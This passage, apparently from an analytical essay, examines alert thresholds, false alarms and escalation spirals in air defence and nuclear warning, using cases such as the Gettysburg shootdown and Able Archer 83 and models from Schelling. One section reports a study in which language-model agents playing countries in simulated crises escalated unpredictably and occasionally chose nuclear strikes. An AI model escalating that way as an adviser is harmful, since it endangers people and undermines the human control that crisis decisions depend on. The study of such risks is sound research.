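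Janes (2020), summarising an Iranian report, writes that the operator tried to notify the air-defence coordination centre, but the recordings indicate that the message never arrived. The message could have exposed the error, because the centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight for take-off four minutes earlier. After getting no reply, the operator judged the aircraft to be a threat and fired, against a standing order to hold fire without the centre's approval. A second missile followed, and Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* gives the time between the two explosions as 12 seconds.

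The Canadian analysts found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, but they assigned most of the responsibility to higher authorities. Iran had placed batteries on high alert next to an international airport and left the airspace open. Its only precaution was to require military permission for each take-off, and it did not warn the airlines. The analysts also thought that commanders had probably delegated the authority to fire to lower ranks than usual because of the alert. Passengers on four other airliners that took off just before Flight 752 had faced the same danger, which suggests that the operator's alert threshold was only part of the problem.

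### Friendly fire, 2024 to 2026

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

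The crew had reason to expect such a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That night the Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than the crew expected. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the returning jets were labeled "unknown".

Several systems that could have corrected the mistake were impaired. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions among ships and planes, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. and had been failing for weeks. The identification friend-or-foe system, which sends a signal to an aircraft and checks for a coded reply, also failed repeatedly. The people on watch did not know this, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A helicopter landing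 on the ship had restricted the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting, and a radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar.

A missing reply to an identification signal is strong evidence of a missile only if friendly aircraft rarely fail to show a reply. Suppose that 5 per cent of unknown contacts are missiles and that friendly aircraft fail to show a reply one time in ten. A missing reply then raises the chance of a missile to about 34 per cent. A crew that believes the system fails only one time in a thousand will put the chance at 98 per cent. Navy investigators described this problem when they blamed "expectation and false belief" that the identification and data systems were working.

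The crew of the *Vincennes* and the crew that shot down Flight 752 had also treated silence as a sign of hostility. Under the crisis rule Blair described, NORAD treated unexplained sensor failures in much the same way.

Deciding to stop firing was as hard as deciding to start. After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us," almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members speaking up when a superior seems wrong. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

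The Navy judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain more harshly than Crowe had judged Rogers. Crowe considered what was in Rogers's mind and concluded that there was "no other prudent or responsible course". The *Gettysburg* investigators considered all the information the captain could have had and called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The captain lost the command about a month after the shooting. The newer standard gives captains a reason to find out which systems are broken. It may also make some of them slower to fire at a real missile, and that harm would not appear in any investigation of a friendly-fire incident.

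Three days after the *Gettysburg* incident, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 tried to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. The damaged plane crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles aimed at a drone had exploded near the plane. As in Tehran, civilian flights were still using airspace where air defence crews were looking for attackers.

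*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counted four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. One pilot survived being hit by Kuwaiti fire, and about a month later an Iranian missile brought down the pilot's next jet (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026). On 4 December, an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after several Iranian drone and missile launches. The American military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The investigation is still going on, so nobody outside it knows whether a person, a display or a broken identification system was at fault.

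### What air defence cannot show about nuclear decisions

These shootdowns are a poor guide to how leaders would act on a nuclear warning. Air-defence crews face real attacks often, so it is reasonable for them to assign a high prior probability to an attack. A warship's captain can fire without asking a president, and may lose the ship by waiting. A nuclear warning passes through several headquarters, and a state with submarines at sea loses little by waiting, while a mistaken launch would cause far greater losses. These differences argue for a much higher threshold for acting on a nuclear warning. NORAD had six serious false alarms in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and none led to a launch, which is consistent with leaders having such a threshold.

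The cases are also a biased sample, because a wrongful shootdown leads to an investigation and a correct decision to hold fire rarely does. They show how crews go wrong but are little help in estimating how often they do.

The earlier stage, in which people turn sensor data into a report, probably does carry over. Officers at a warning centre also work from expectations, depend on equipment whose faults they may not know about, and have a few minutes to reach someone by telephone. If the report that reaches a leader is wrong, a high action threshold is the only protection left.

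Survey evidence suggests that this protection may depend on how officials present the choice. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. The strike was preferred to continuing the ground war by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million.

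When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent. The threshold formula assumes that a decision-maker's F grows with the number of deaths, but for these participants it barely did until they could compare the two strikes. They were members of the public deciding on a first use of nuclear weapons, so the result is only a hint about leaders facing a warning. Still, it is a reason to doubt that accurate data alone would keep the action threshold where it should be. Slovic and Lin add that AI can deliver warnings and images faster than people can absorb them, and that an official can misread even a correct warning, such as a report that missile launchers are moving.

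### Trusting the machine

Automation bias has two forms. A person may follow a machine's wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. For a missile warning crew, the first leads to false alarms and the second to misses.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in a 1999 study. Students did a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some with none. Those without the aid caught nearly all the events they were meant to notice. Those with it missed about four in ten of the events it failed to report. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two times in three, even though instruments they knew were accurate contradicted it. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found fewer such errors among people who knew they would have to account for their performance or accuracy. This gives some support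 to the Navy's harsher standard in the *Gettysburg* case.

Students in a simulator have little at stake, and professionals may do better. The most relevant test of a security decision is larger but has the same limitation. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People's use of the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person.

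Petrov fits this pattern. Chatham House quotes Bruce Blair's view that Petrov had not learned to accept "computers' assessments as final", and weeks of debugging had shown him how the computer went wrong. But one case is weak evidence, and the pattern is not reassuring for newer systems. A crew given a short course on a machine-learning classifier may be in the most trusting group, and few warning officers will ever have debugged one.

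The crew of the *Vincennes* misjudged the aircraft's altitude even though the computer displayed it correctly. Their error was closer to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, than to automation bias, for which the case is often cited. A more trustworthy computer would have helped only if it had also been easier to read. The Tehran operator, by contrast, did trust a wrong display. So did the NORAD officers who saw 2,200 missiles in 1979, until they checked with the sensor sites.

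### When alarms keep coming

People also learn from alarms that aren't followed by an attack. The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine, where Dave Van Dijcke, Austin Wright and Mark Polyak used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people moved after air-raid alerts. Their 2023 study found that people responded strongly early in the invasion and less as the war went on. They estimated that responses to the alerts had prevented 35 to 45 per cent of civilian casualties, and that another 8 to 15 per cent could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

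False alarms may not be the only cause of the decline. People in a long war also get used to danger, and going to a shelter several times a day disrupts sleep and work. Research on tornado warnings separates the causes a little better. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected.

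Unlike civilians, who can ignore a siren, a warning crew has to open a checklist and call the sensor sites whether or not it believes the screen. But Soviet officers who received regular false alarms came to regard the warning system as unreliable, and on the *Gettysburg* a run of equipment faults went largely unrepaired and unreported. In both cases people responded to repeated problems by paying less attention to them. That helped in Petrov's case but nearly killed four people on the *Gettysburg*.

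This limits what a lower alert threshold can achieve. In the worked example, moving from the calm cutoff to the crisis cutoff raises the share of attacks detected from 76 to 97 per cent. If the extra false alarms make crews believe a real alert only 78 per cent as often as before, the whole gain disappears. The imaginary detector gives too few false alarms for anyone to tire of them, but NORAD's crews, who held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, could have tired of theirs.

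### Telling an operator that tension is high

None of these experiments varied the level of political tension, so the evidence for how warnings of a possible attack affect operators comes from the cases. The *Vincennes* crew had heard about a possible holiday attack, and the Tehran operator was on high alert for American reprisals. In each case the warning made it easier to accept an ambiguous or false picture as hostile, and it came with no similar warning about the equipment or the civilian traffic.

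That omission matters because a crisis can change both the chance of attack and the reliability of the sensors. An operator told only that tension is high has reason to trust the alerts more, even though they may be less reliable. If the software has already lowered its threshold because of the tension, an operator who also trusts its alerts more will count the tension twice.

Telling crews more precisely what to expect solves only part of the problem. Petrov's detailed picture of an attack helped him because the five reported missiles did not match it. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected F-14s from Bandar Abbas, which made an airliner from the same airfield look like one. An enemy who knows what a crew expects can also make an attack look different.

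It would probably be more useful to tell operators which systems have failed since yesterday, which units have just moved, which civilian flights have clearance, and which tests and exercises are due. Each of these facts helps them judge whether a particular track is real. The Tehran operator needed to know about one take-off four minutes earlier far more than the alert level.

The commander could then still judge the tension, and would combine that judgement with the crew's report of how strongly the sensors point to an attack. Under this arrangement, Petrov would have had to leave out his first reason, that a surprise attack was unlikely. He could still have reported the small number of missiles and the system's poor record, and these reasons would have been just as good during a crisis as at any other time.

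## What happens when each side's alerts raise the other's fears

The threshold formula assumes that a warning centre can estimate the chance of attack but not affect it. But if the adversary's sensors or spies detect bombers dispersing or submarines leaving port, it may come to fear an attack, and a frightened government is more likely to strike. A country that lowers its alert threshold because of tension can therefore add to the tension, which gives it a reason to lower the threshold again.

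### The burglar and the warning system

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The chapter on surprise attack in Schelling (1980), a reissue of the 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But each may shoot because the other might shoot, or might expect to be shot, and so on.

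For two states, Schelling used the payoffs below. Each number is the value to the side choosing the row.

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Both sides do best if both wait. Suppose the other side has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Waiting is still the better choice as long as that chance is below 50 per cent, which is Ellsberg's critical risk for these payoffs because F and M are both 0.5.

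Schelling at first did not find the spiral of suspicion he was looking for. If the known danger is too small to make either side attack, each side knows this and knows that the other knows it, so fear of the other's fear gives neither a reason to attack. If the danger from either side is large enough to make the other attack, both attack at once.

If the householder and the burglar shoot from nerves, their fear spirals because each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Schelling saw that warning systems can create the same spiral between calm governments. In this version of the model, each side chooses how reliably its system will catch an attack. A setting that catches more attacks also produces more false alarms, and each side responds to an alarm by attacking. When the enemy seems more likely to strike, a careful government accepts more false alarms to avoid being surprised.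 That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the enemy adjusts its own system in the same direction.

A hypothetical case shows how warning systems can leave both sides worse off, even though each side gains from having one whatever the other does. Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and a system that detects a share R of attacks has an R²/20 chance of leading its owner to attack on a false alarm. With no warning systems, Schelling's payoffs give each side an expected value of 0.90. If only one side has a system and sets it to maximise its own expected value, that side gets 0.91 and the other gets 0.87. If both have one, each settles on detecting about 44 per cent of attacks, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, and each gets 0.88, less than if neither had a system.

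The model allows only war as a response to an alarm, so this result doesn't justify scrapping radars. It does show that a threshold can be right for each side separately and still be too low for both. An agreement to react less readily would be hard to enforce, because nobody can inspect how officers will interpret ambiguous evidence in the future. Schelling suggested improving the equipment instead, and thought the richer side might even pay for the other's warning system. However, some technical improvements could make both sides more likely to attack by mistake.

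### Peace under slight uncertainty

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found a second way in which fear can lead rational governments into conflict. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. Each group benefits from every period of peace. An attack ends the game, and each group's payoff then depends on whether it attacked by surprise, was attacked by surprise or attacked at the same time as the other.

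If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as permanent peace is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. How badly the victim of a surprise would fare makes no difference, because nobody expects to be one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then gave each side its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Neither can now be sure that the other sees things the same way. However small the error, peace between two equal sides survives only if

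value of peace − value of attacking by surprise > value of a simultaneous war − value of being surprised.

The left side is F, as in Ellsberg's version of the threshold formula, and the right side is M. Peace therefore survives only if the critical risk is above 50 per cent. Schelling's payoffs give a critical risk of exactly 50 per cent, so making a surprise attack slightly worse for its victim would end the peace. Two governments with critical risks of 20 per cent, like the exposed one in the earlier example based on Ellsberg, could stay at peace if they had exact and shared knowledge, but not if they had even slight doubt.

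More weapons can make war less or more likely, because they make attacking less attractive but being surprised worse. Chassang and Padro i Miquel concluded that very destructive weapons, such as nuclear ones, typically deter, while weapons of intermediate power may make war more likely. Their model is only an indirect guide to warning, because its uncertainty is about the value of peace rather than a radar track. It does suggest that more precise information cannot replace forces that would survive a surprise attack. Such forces lower M, which makes the condition for peace easier to meet.

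### A simple feedback loop

A small calculation shows how much the strength of each side's reaction matters. Let side A's alert level be a number for how far its forces and thresholds have moved from their peacetime settings. Something outside the relationship, such as a false alarm or a coup in a third country, raises A's level by a shock s. Each side also raises its own level by g times the other's:

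A = s + gB and B = gA.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = s + g²A, so A settles at s/(1 − g²) and B at gs/(1 − g²). In the table, the shock is 1, and one exchange is B reacting to A and A reacting back.

| g | A's level after five exchanges | A's final level | B's final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 6 | No limit | No limit |
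| 1.1 | 10.2 | No limit | No limit |

At g = 0.5, the loop adds a third to the original shock. At 0.9, the other side's reactions account for four fifths of A's final level, although A's officers may see only a neighbour growing steadily more hostile. If the two sides react with different strengths, the product of those strengths replaces g². The loop settles only if that product is below 1, which is the condition Schelling derived for a stable equilibrium in the warning model.

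The numbers are only illustrative, because real alert levels have a ceiling and reactions may not stay proportional. The column for five exchanges is probably more realistic, since it shows no sudden jump at g = 1. In a short crisis, the number of exchanges that can take place matters most. If each takes two days, five take ten days, and diplomats can interrupt them. If software on both sides detects the other's changes and adjusts within an hour, five exchanges take only an afternoon.

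### What strengthens or weakens the loop

Suppose that officers' ordinary reactions give each side a g of 0.5, which makes A's final level 1.33 times the shock. If both sides install software that lowers the alert threshold as the other's activity rises, and the resulting alerts raise each side's g to 0.8, A's final level becomes 2.8 times the shock. If only A installs it, the figure is 1.67. The size of the increase in g depends on what the alerts set off. A lower threshold that leads only to more telephone calls inside a command post adds almost nothing, because the other side cannot see them, but one that sends aircraft into the air adds a lot.

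Hiding precautions weakens the same link. If each side could see only half of the other's response, g would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the final level would fall to 1.19.

A better estimate of how often a rival goes on alert without planning an attack also weakens the loop. Suppose a rival preparing to attack would put its forces on alert nine times in ten, while in quiet times it does so on one day in 100. An alert then multiplies the odds of attack by 90. But if the rival answers half of the other side's alerts with its own, an alert that follows one of them multiplies the odds by only 1.8. With the earlier crisis prior of one in a thousand, the chance of attack is then about 0.2 per cent, whereas using the quiet-time multiplier would give 8 per cent. Software that tracks a rival's activity without a record of its own side's recent moves will make this mistake every time, which strengthens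 the loop.

More sensitive detectors help in a different way, by making false alarms rarer. If the curves in the worked example were ten standard deviations apart instead of six, the best crisis cutoff would produce about 2,600 times fewer false alarms, so fewer shocks would enter the loop.

Reassuring the other side is hard because a government planning an attack would also deny it. Schelling distinguished inspection that catches the guilty from inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence. In a crisis, a government needs the second kind. It may want to display its aircraft to the other side's radar, or show that the forces it would need for an all-out attack have not moved. Schelling suggested giving arms inspectors more people and communications than their routine work required, so that both sides could use the extra capacity in an emergency.

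### Able Archer 83

The best-known test of the loop is Able Archer 83, NATO's annual rehearsal of its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, held from 7 to 11 November 1983. It came six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, when the first new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. In the script, Soviet forces crossed into West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

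*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists several features, drawn from declassified records, that were new in 1983. The wider series of exercises included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers. Commands moved to their alternate war headquarters, participants sent messages moving imaginary forces through every alert phase, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

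The Soviet military reacted more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions and, from 4 to 10 November, stopped all other flights, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports that fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs stood on 24-hour alert in East Germany. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO exercise led to the Soviets arming 100 jets* adds that the alert order covered one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment, at 30 minutes' notice.

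The Americans did not respond in kind. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the Western one. He did not know the full extent of the Soviet alert. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the whole Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had been put on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memo written on retirement, Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given" with that knowledge.

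That memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to write its 1990 review, for which it interviewed American and British officials more than 75 times and read hundreds of documents. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", and called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

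Historians who have worked in Eastern European archives mostly reject the view that NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise set off a Soviet war scare. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak intelligence report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner in September. Several senior officers later denied that there had been any scare.

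Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness. Officers at missile bases were told that an attack was more likely because of the Soviet national holiday on 7 November, and commanders also wanted to remind Washington that they were ready. Miles thinks KGB worries about a surprise attack had little effect because RYaN was still in development.

The records released in 2021 strengthened the evidence for an alert, but they are American intelligence reports and do not establish what the Politburo thought. A month after the release, Miles (2021) still called the scare a myth in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. American officials also disagreed among themselves. The National Security Archive notes that a CIA response to Perroots admitted intelligence failures and the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences". Important Soviet files remain closed, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet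 leader, was too ill to attend meetings, so the minutes may leave something out. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his sickbed.

On the evidence so far, Miles has the better case about the leadership, and there is little support for the claim that the world came within hours of war. The alert of the air armies is much harder to dismiss. A loop of alerts can start without frightened leaders, because an alert meant as a reminder of strength looks the same to the other side as one ordered out of fear.

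In the calculation's terms, the Soviet g was above zero and the American g that week was close to zero, so the loop stopped after the Soviet reaction. We cannot tell from Able Archer what a second exchange would have led to. American restraint came partly from Perroots's judgement and partly from slow intelligence. A system that had delivered the news from Poland at once, and lowered an alert threshold in response, would have removed the protection that slow intelligence gave.

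### When a regional war reaches the warning sensors

Strategists call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. Hayes pointed out that the American system that warns troops of shorter-range missiles shares satellites and ground stations with the one that warns of an attack on North America. An enemy in a purely conventional war would have good reason to blind such a system to help its own missiles get through, but this would also deprive the other country of part of its nuclear warning.

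If the enemy destroys the radar in the two-sensor version of the worked example, keeping to one false alarm in 165 years with the satellite alone raises the share of attacks missed from 3 to 46 per cent, as calculated earlier. Keeping misses at 3 per cent means about three false alarms a year. With F and M equal, the threshold formula gives a compromise that misses 31 per cent of attacks and produces a false alarm about every 31 years. Every choice is worse than before the strike, even though the prior probability of a nuclear attack has not changed.

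In practice the prior would change too, and that would start the loop. By Blair's account, NORAD counted an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. Russian doctrine allowed leaders to consider striking first if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning system. A country whose radar was bombed might put bombers in the air to make up for the lost warning. The side that bombed it would see a nuclear alert in response to what it considered a conventional raid, and might well raise its own alert level.

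An accidental outage can start the same sequence if nobody can explain it quickly. How much an outage should raise the estimated chance of nuclear attack depends on how often the sensor would be lost anyway. If an enemy would certainly blind a radar before a nuclear attack, but would also hit it three times in ten in a conventional war, losing the radar multiplies the odds of nuclear attack by only 3.3. If the chance was one in a thousand before the loss, it rises to about 0.3 per cent. An officer who relied on peacetime experience, in which nobody bombs the radar, would reach a far higher figure.

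A third country could also cause the shock. Schelling noted that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two others with an act that was hard to trace, and damaging a warning radar would be an effective way to do this.

### Simulated crises with language models

If governments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise on crises, the models' habits could become part of g. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began quietly, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack.

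All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even from the quiet start. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, as in the loop described above, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' written reasons involved deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old, so the results don't predict what current models would do. Rivera and colleagues also warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected the models' behaviour.

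In the more recent *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) draw on causal models, earlier research and historical cases. They consider it somewhat likely that regional wars will become more dangerous for the great powers as AI shortens the time for decisions and weakens the means of calming a conflict. They do not estimate the size of the change.

Neither work provides much evidence about alert thresholds. Rivera's simulated countries learned each day what the others had openly done. They had no satellites that might mistake sunlight for a launch, and they never had to decide whether an attack was under way. Each turn lasted a day, whereas a missile crew has minutes. A more useful experiment would give two simulated governments noisy warnings, raise one side's alert level at random, and measure how much the other's rose in response. This would directly estimate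 g for the simulated governments, and repeating it with people in both roles would show whether machines react more strongly.

### When vigilance deters and good warning calms

All of this assumes that one side's alert makes the other more likely to escalate. Deterrence assumes the opposite, that an adversary who sees a prepared opponent will decide not to attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) derives conditions for each. It finds that aggression encourages aggression if the losses from war are fairly small and the advantage of moving first is large, and that otherwise toughness on one side makes the other more cautious.

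In the feedback calculation, caution makes g negative. If A still raises its level by 0.5 for each unit of B's, but B lowers its own by 0.5 for each unit of A's, A settles at 0.8 times the shock, so the loop dampens the crisis. Nuclear war is as destructive as a war can be, which favours the deterrence side of the argument, but the advantage of moving first depends on how many of the victim's weapons and leaders would survive. The same two states could therefore have a negative g when their forces are safe and a positive one when they are exposed.

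Schelling thought that a country warned of an attack might deter it by visibly getting ready, using measures that work well for a few days but are impossible to keep up for years. Aircraft can stay in the air, crews can work around the clock, and a government can ground civilian flights so that its radars have less to sort out. But an enemy may wait until fuel runs out and crews tire, and the tired side may then feel that it has to strike or lose its advantage. Schelling recommended choosing measures that a country can sustain and using the days gained for urgent negotiations.

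Visible readiness also has a bargaining purpose. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models a crisis in which the stakes are too low for either state to deliberately launch a nuclear first strike. It starts from Schelling's idea that conventional forces affect both the local balance and the risk of nuclear war. A government that sends more forces forward may thus strengthen its position while increasing that risk.

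Accurate warning can calm a government even while its adversary is doing something alarming. During Able Archer, according to Miles, Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on the network that would carry NATO's nuclear release orders, and believed they would recognise a real order. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. If a real attack would have produced a recognisable order 99 times in 100, hearing none would have cut the odds of imminent attack to about a hundredth of their previous level. Most signs on RYaN's list could have justified only a much smaller change in the other direction.

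The US National Security Council had also kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Such signals work only if the other side can see them, as Soviet officers could hear the test signal. If the alliance had hidden everything, the Soviets would have had less evidence that no attack was coming. This limits the advantage of hiding precautions. A hidden alert cannot deter anyone, and if the adversary discovers it, the secrecy will make it look more like preparation for a surprise attack than an open alert would.

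## Separate thresholds for precautions and for retaliation

An alert can lead to a telephone call, a bomber takeoff or a missile launch, and tension affects each of these differently. A warning system could therefore require less evidence than usual for some responses during a crisis and the usual amount for others.

Militaries already separate thresholds in similar ways. Under Strategic Command's Instruction 534-16, a theatre warning can rest on weaker evidence than a warning of an attack on North America. The Soviet launch procedure is a closer precedent. Podvig notes that the preliminary command was not a launch order, so the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. The launch order itself normally had to wait for nuclear detonations.

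### A staged scheme

The table gives one possible scheme for a state whose submarines or mobile missiles would survive a first strike. The time limits are guesses that a warning centre would have to test in exercises.

| Response | Evidence required in a crisis | Who may change the requirement | When the change lapses | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look: call the sensor sites, check for tests and faults | Less | Senior officer on watch | At the end of the shift, unless the next officer renews it | The reason, and the result of each call |
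| Extra staff and hidden protection | Less | Commander of the warning centre | After 7 days | The estimated chance of attack and the reports behind it |
| Visible dispersal of bombers or submarines | The same or more | Defence minister or head of government | After 72 hours | How the adversary may interpret it, and any message sent to its government |
| Launch before impact | The same: two physically different kinds of sensor, each confirmed by its own site | Head of government, in calm times only | No crisis changes allowed | The raw data from each sensor, and who confirmed them |

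**The second look** is the easiest case for a lower threshold. Suppose a needless check is a ten-thousandth as bad as failing to check during an attack, the ratio used earlier for calling in staff. In the worked example, the best cutoff for a check is 3.77 in calm times and 2.62 in a crisis. At 2.62, the crew would fail to check one attack in 2,800, compared with one in 31 at the ordinary crisis cutoff of 4.15. Needless checks would happen about once every seven months, or every 25 days if the crisis also made the sensors noisier, as in the earlier example.

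Real centres are busier than that. At NORAD's 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 conferences on a possible threat, and a threshold low enough to triple that number would mean about two a day. Extra staff could probably cope for some weeks. The bigger danger is that a check runs out of time. If leaders treat an unresolved alarm as evidence of attack, as in Barrett and colleagues' model, more checks increase the danger. The lower threshold is safe only if an unfinished check counts as no evidence, and the log should record whether crews followed that rule.

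**Hidden protection** covers steps such as testing back-up generators, opening spare telephone lines and bringing crews to shorter notice in their quarters. An adversary may find out about these steps, and the secrecy then looks sinister. Commanders can limit the damage by choosing steps that would be of little use to an attacker. Moving leaders to bunkers would be useful to an attacker, and RYaN's officers watched evacuation sites for signs of it, so it belongs with the visible steps.

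Holding the threshold for **visible dispersal** steady can do real harm. In the worked example, keeping the calm cutoff during a crisis means missing 24 per cent of attacks instead of 3, and the bombers would still be on their runways when an undetected attack arrived. A government may be able to avoid choosing whether to shift the threshold by dispersing some aircraft early in a crisis, as an announced political decision, and keeping them dispersed for weeks. An adversary would probably find this less frightening than a mass take-off at night, minutes after a radar fault.

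The threshold for **launch before impact** stays the same because a higher prior probability of attack cannot make up for a missing sensor. On the earlier figures, one convincing sensor report in a crisis puts the chance of attack at 27 per cent, far below the 99 per cent needed for a launch.

An adversary who knows the rule can blind the radars first, leaving the state unable to launch before impact and reliant on whatever survives. If submarines attack from close to the coast, the rule removes nearly all of the option to launch before impact even if the radars work. The scheme therefore suits a state with well-protected forces. A state whose whole arsenal could be destroyed on the ground would not keep to the rule in a crisis, whatever it had promised, and should spend money on protecting its forces before improving its thresholds.

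The time limits are open to the same kind of abuse. If an adversary learns that the lower thresholds lapse after seven days, it can wait until the eighth day to act. The system should therefore remind someone a day ahead and require a decision, rather than reset automatically. It is more likely, though, that officers will renew the change every week without thinking. Requiring a new reason each time and sending the log to someone outside the warning centre would make that harder.

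### Looking for reasons that an alarm is false

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes using an algorithm to persuade leaders who fear an attack that none is happening. Most other proposals for AI in warning systems aim to find attacks faster. Sankaran cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the present system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". The algorithm would be trained on past false alerts and would judge new alerts against them. According to SIPRI, opaque recommendations from decision-support software tend to bias leaders towards acting, and the algorithm might also offset that bias.

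How much such a tool would help depends on how often it explains away a real attack. Suppose it finds an innocent explanation for 90 of every 100 false alarms and wrongly finds one for 1 in every 100 real attacks. In a crisis, with a convincing picture on the screen, the chance of attack is 27 per cent before the tool searches. If it finds an explanation, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. If it finds nothing, the chance rises to 78 per cent, because a false alarm would usually have had an explanation, so a tool built to encourage restraint would sometimes increase alarm.

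Suppose the designers want restraint so much that the tool also explains away 30 of every 100 real attacks. An explanation then lowers the chance that an attack is real only to about 11 per cent. Leaders who understood this would give the tool little weight, and leaders who did not would sometimes dismiss a real attack because of the tool's explanation.

Past false alarms also make poor training data. They are few, and most had causes that nobody had anticipated, so a program that learned to recognise them might do badly on the next one. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that machine learning could prevent serious errors in a crisis but cautions that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

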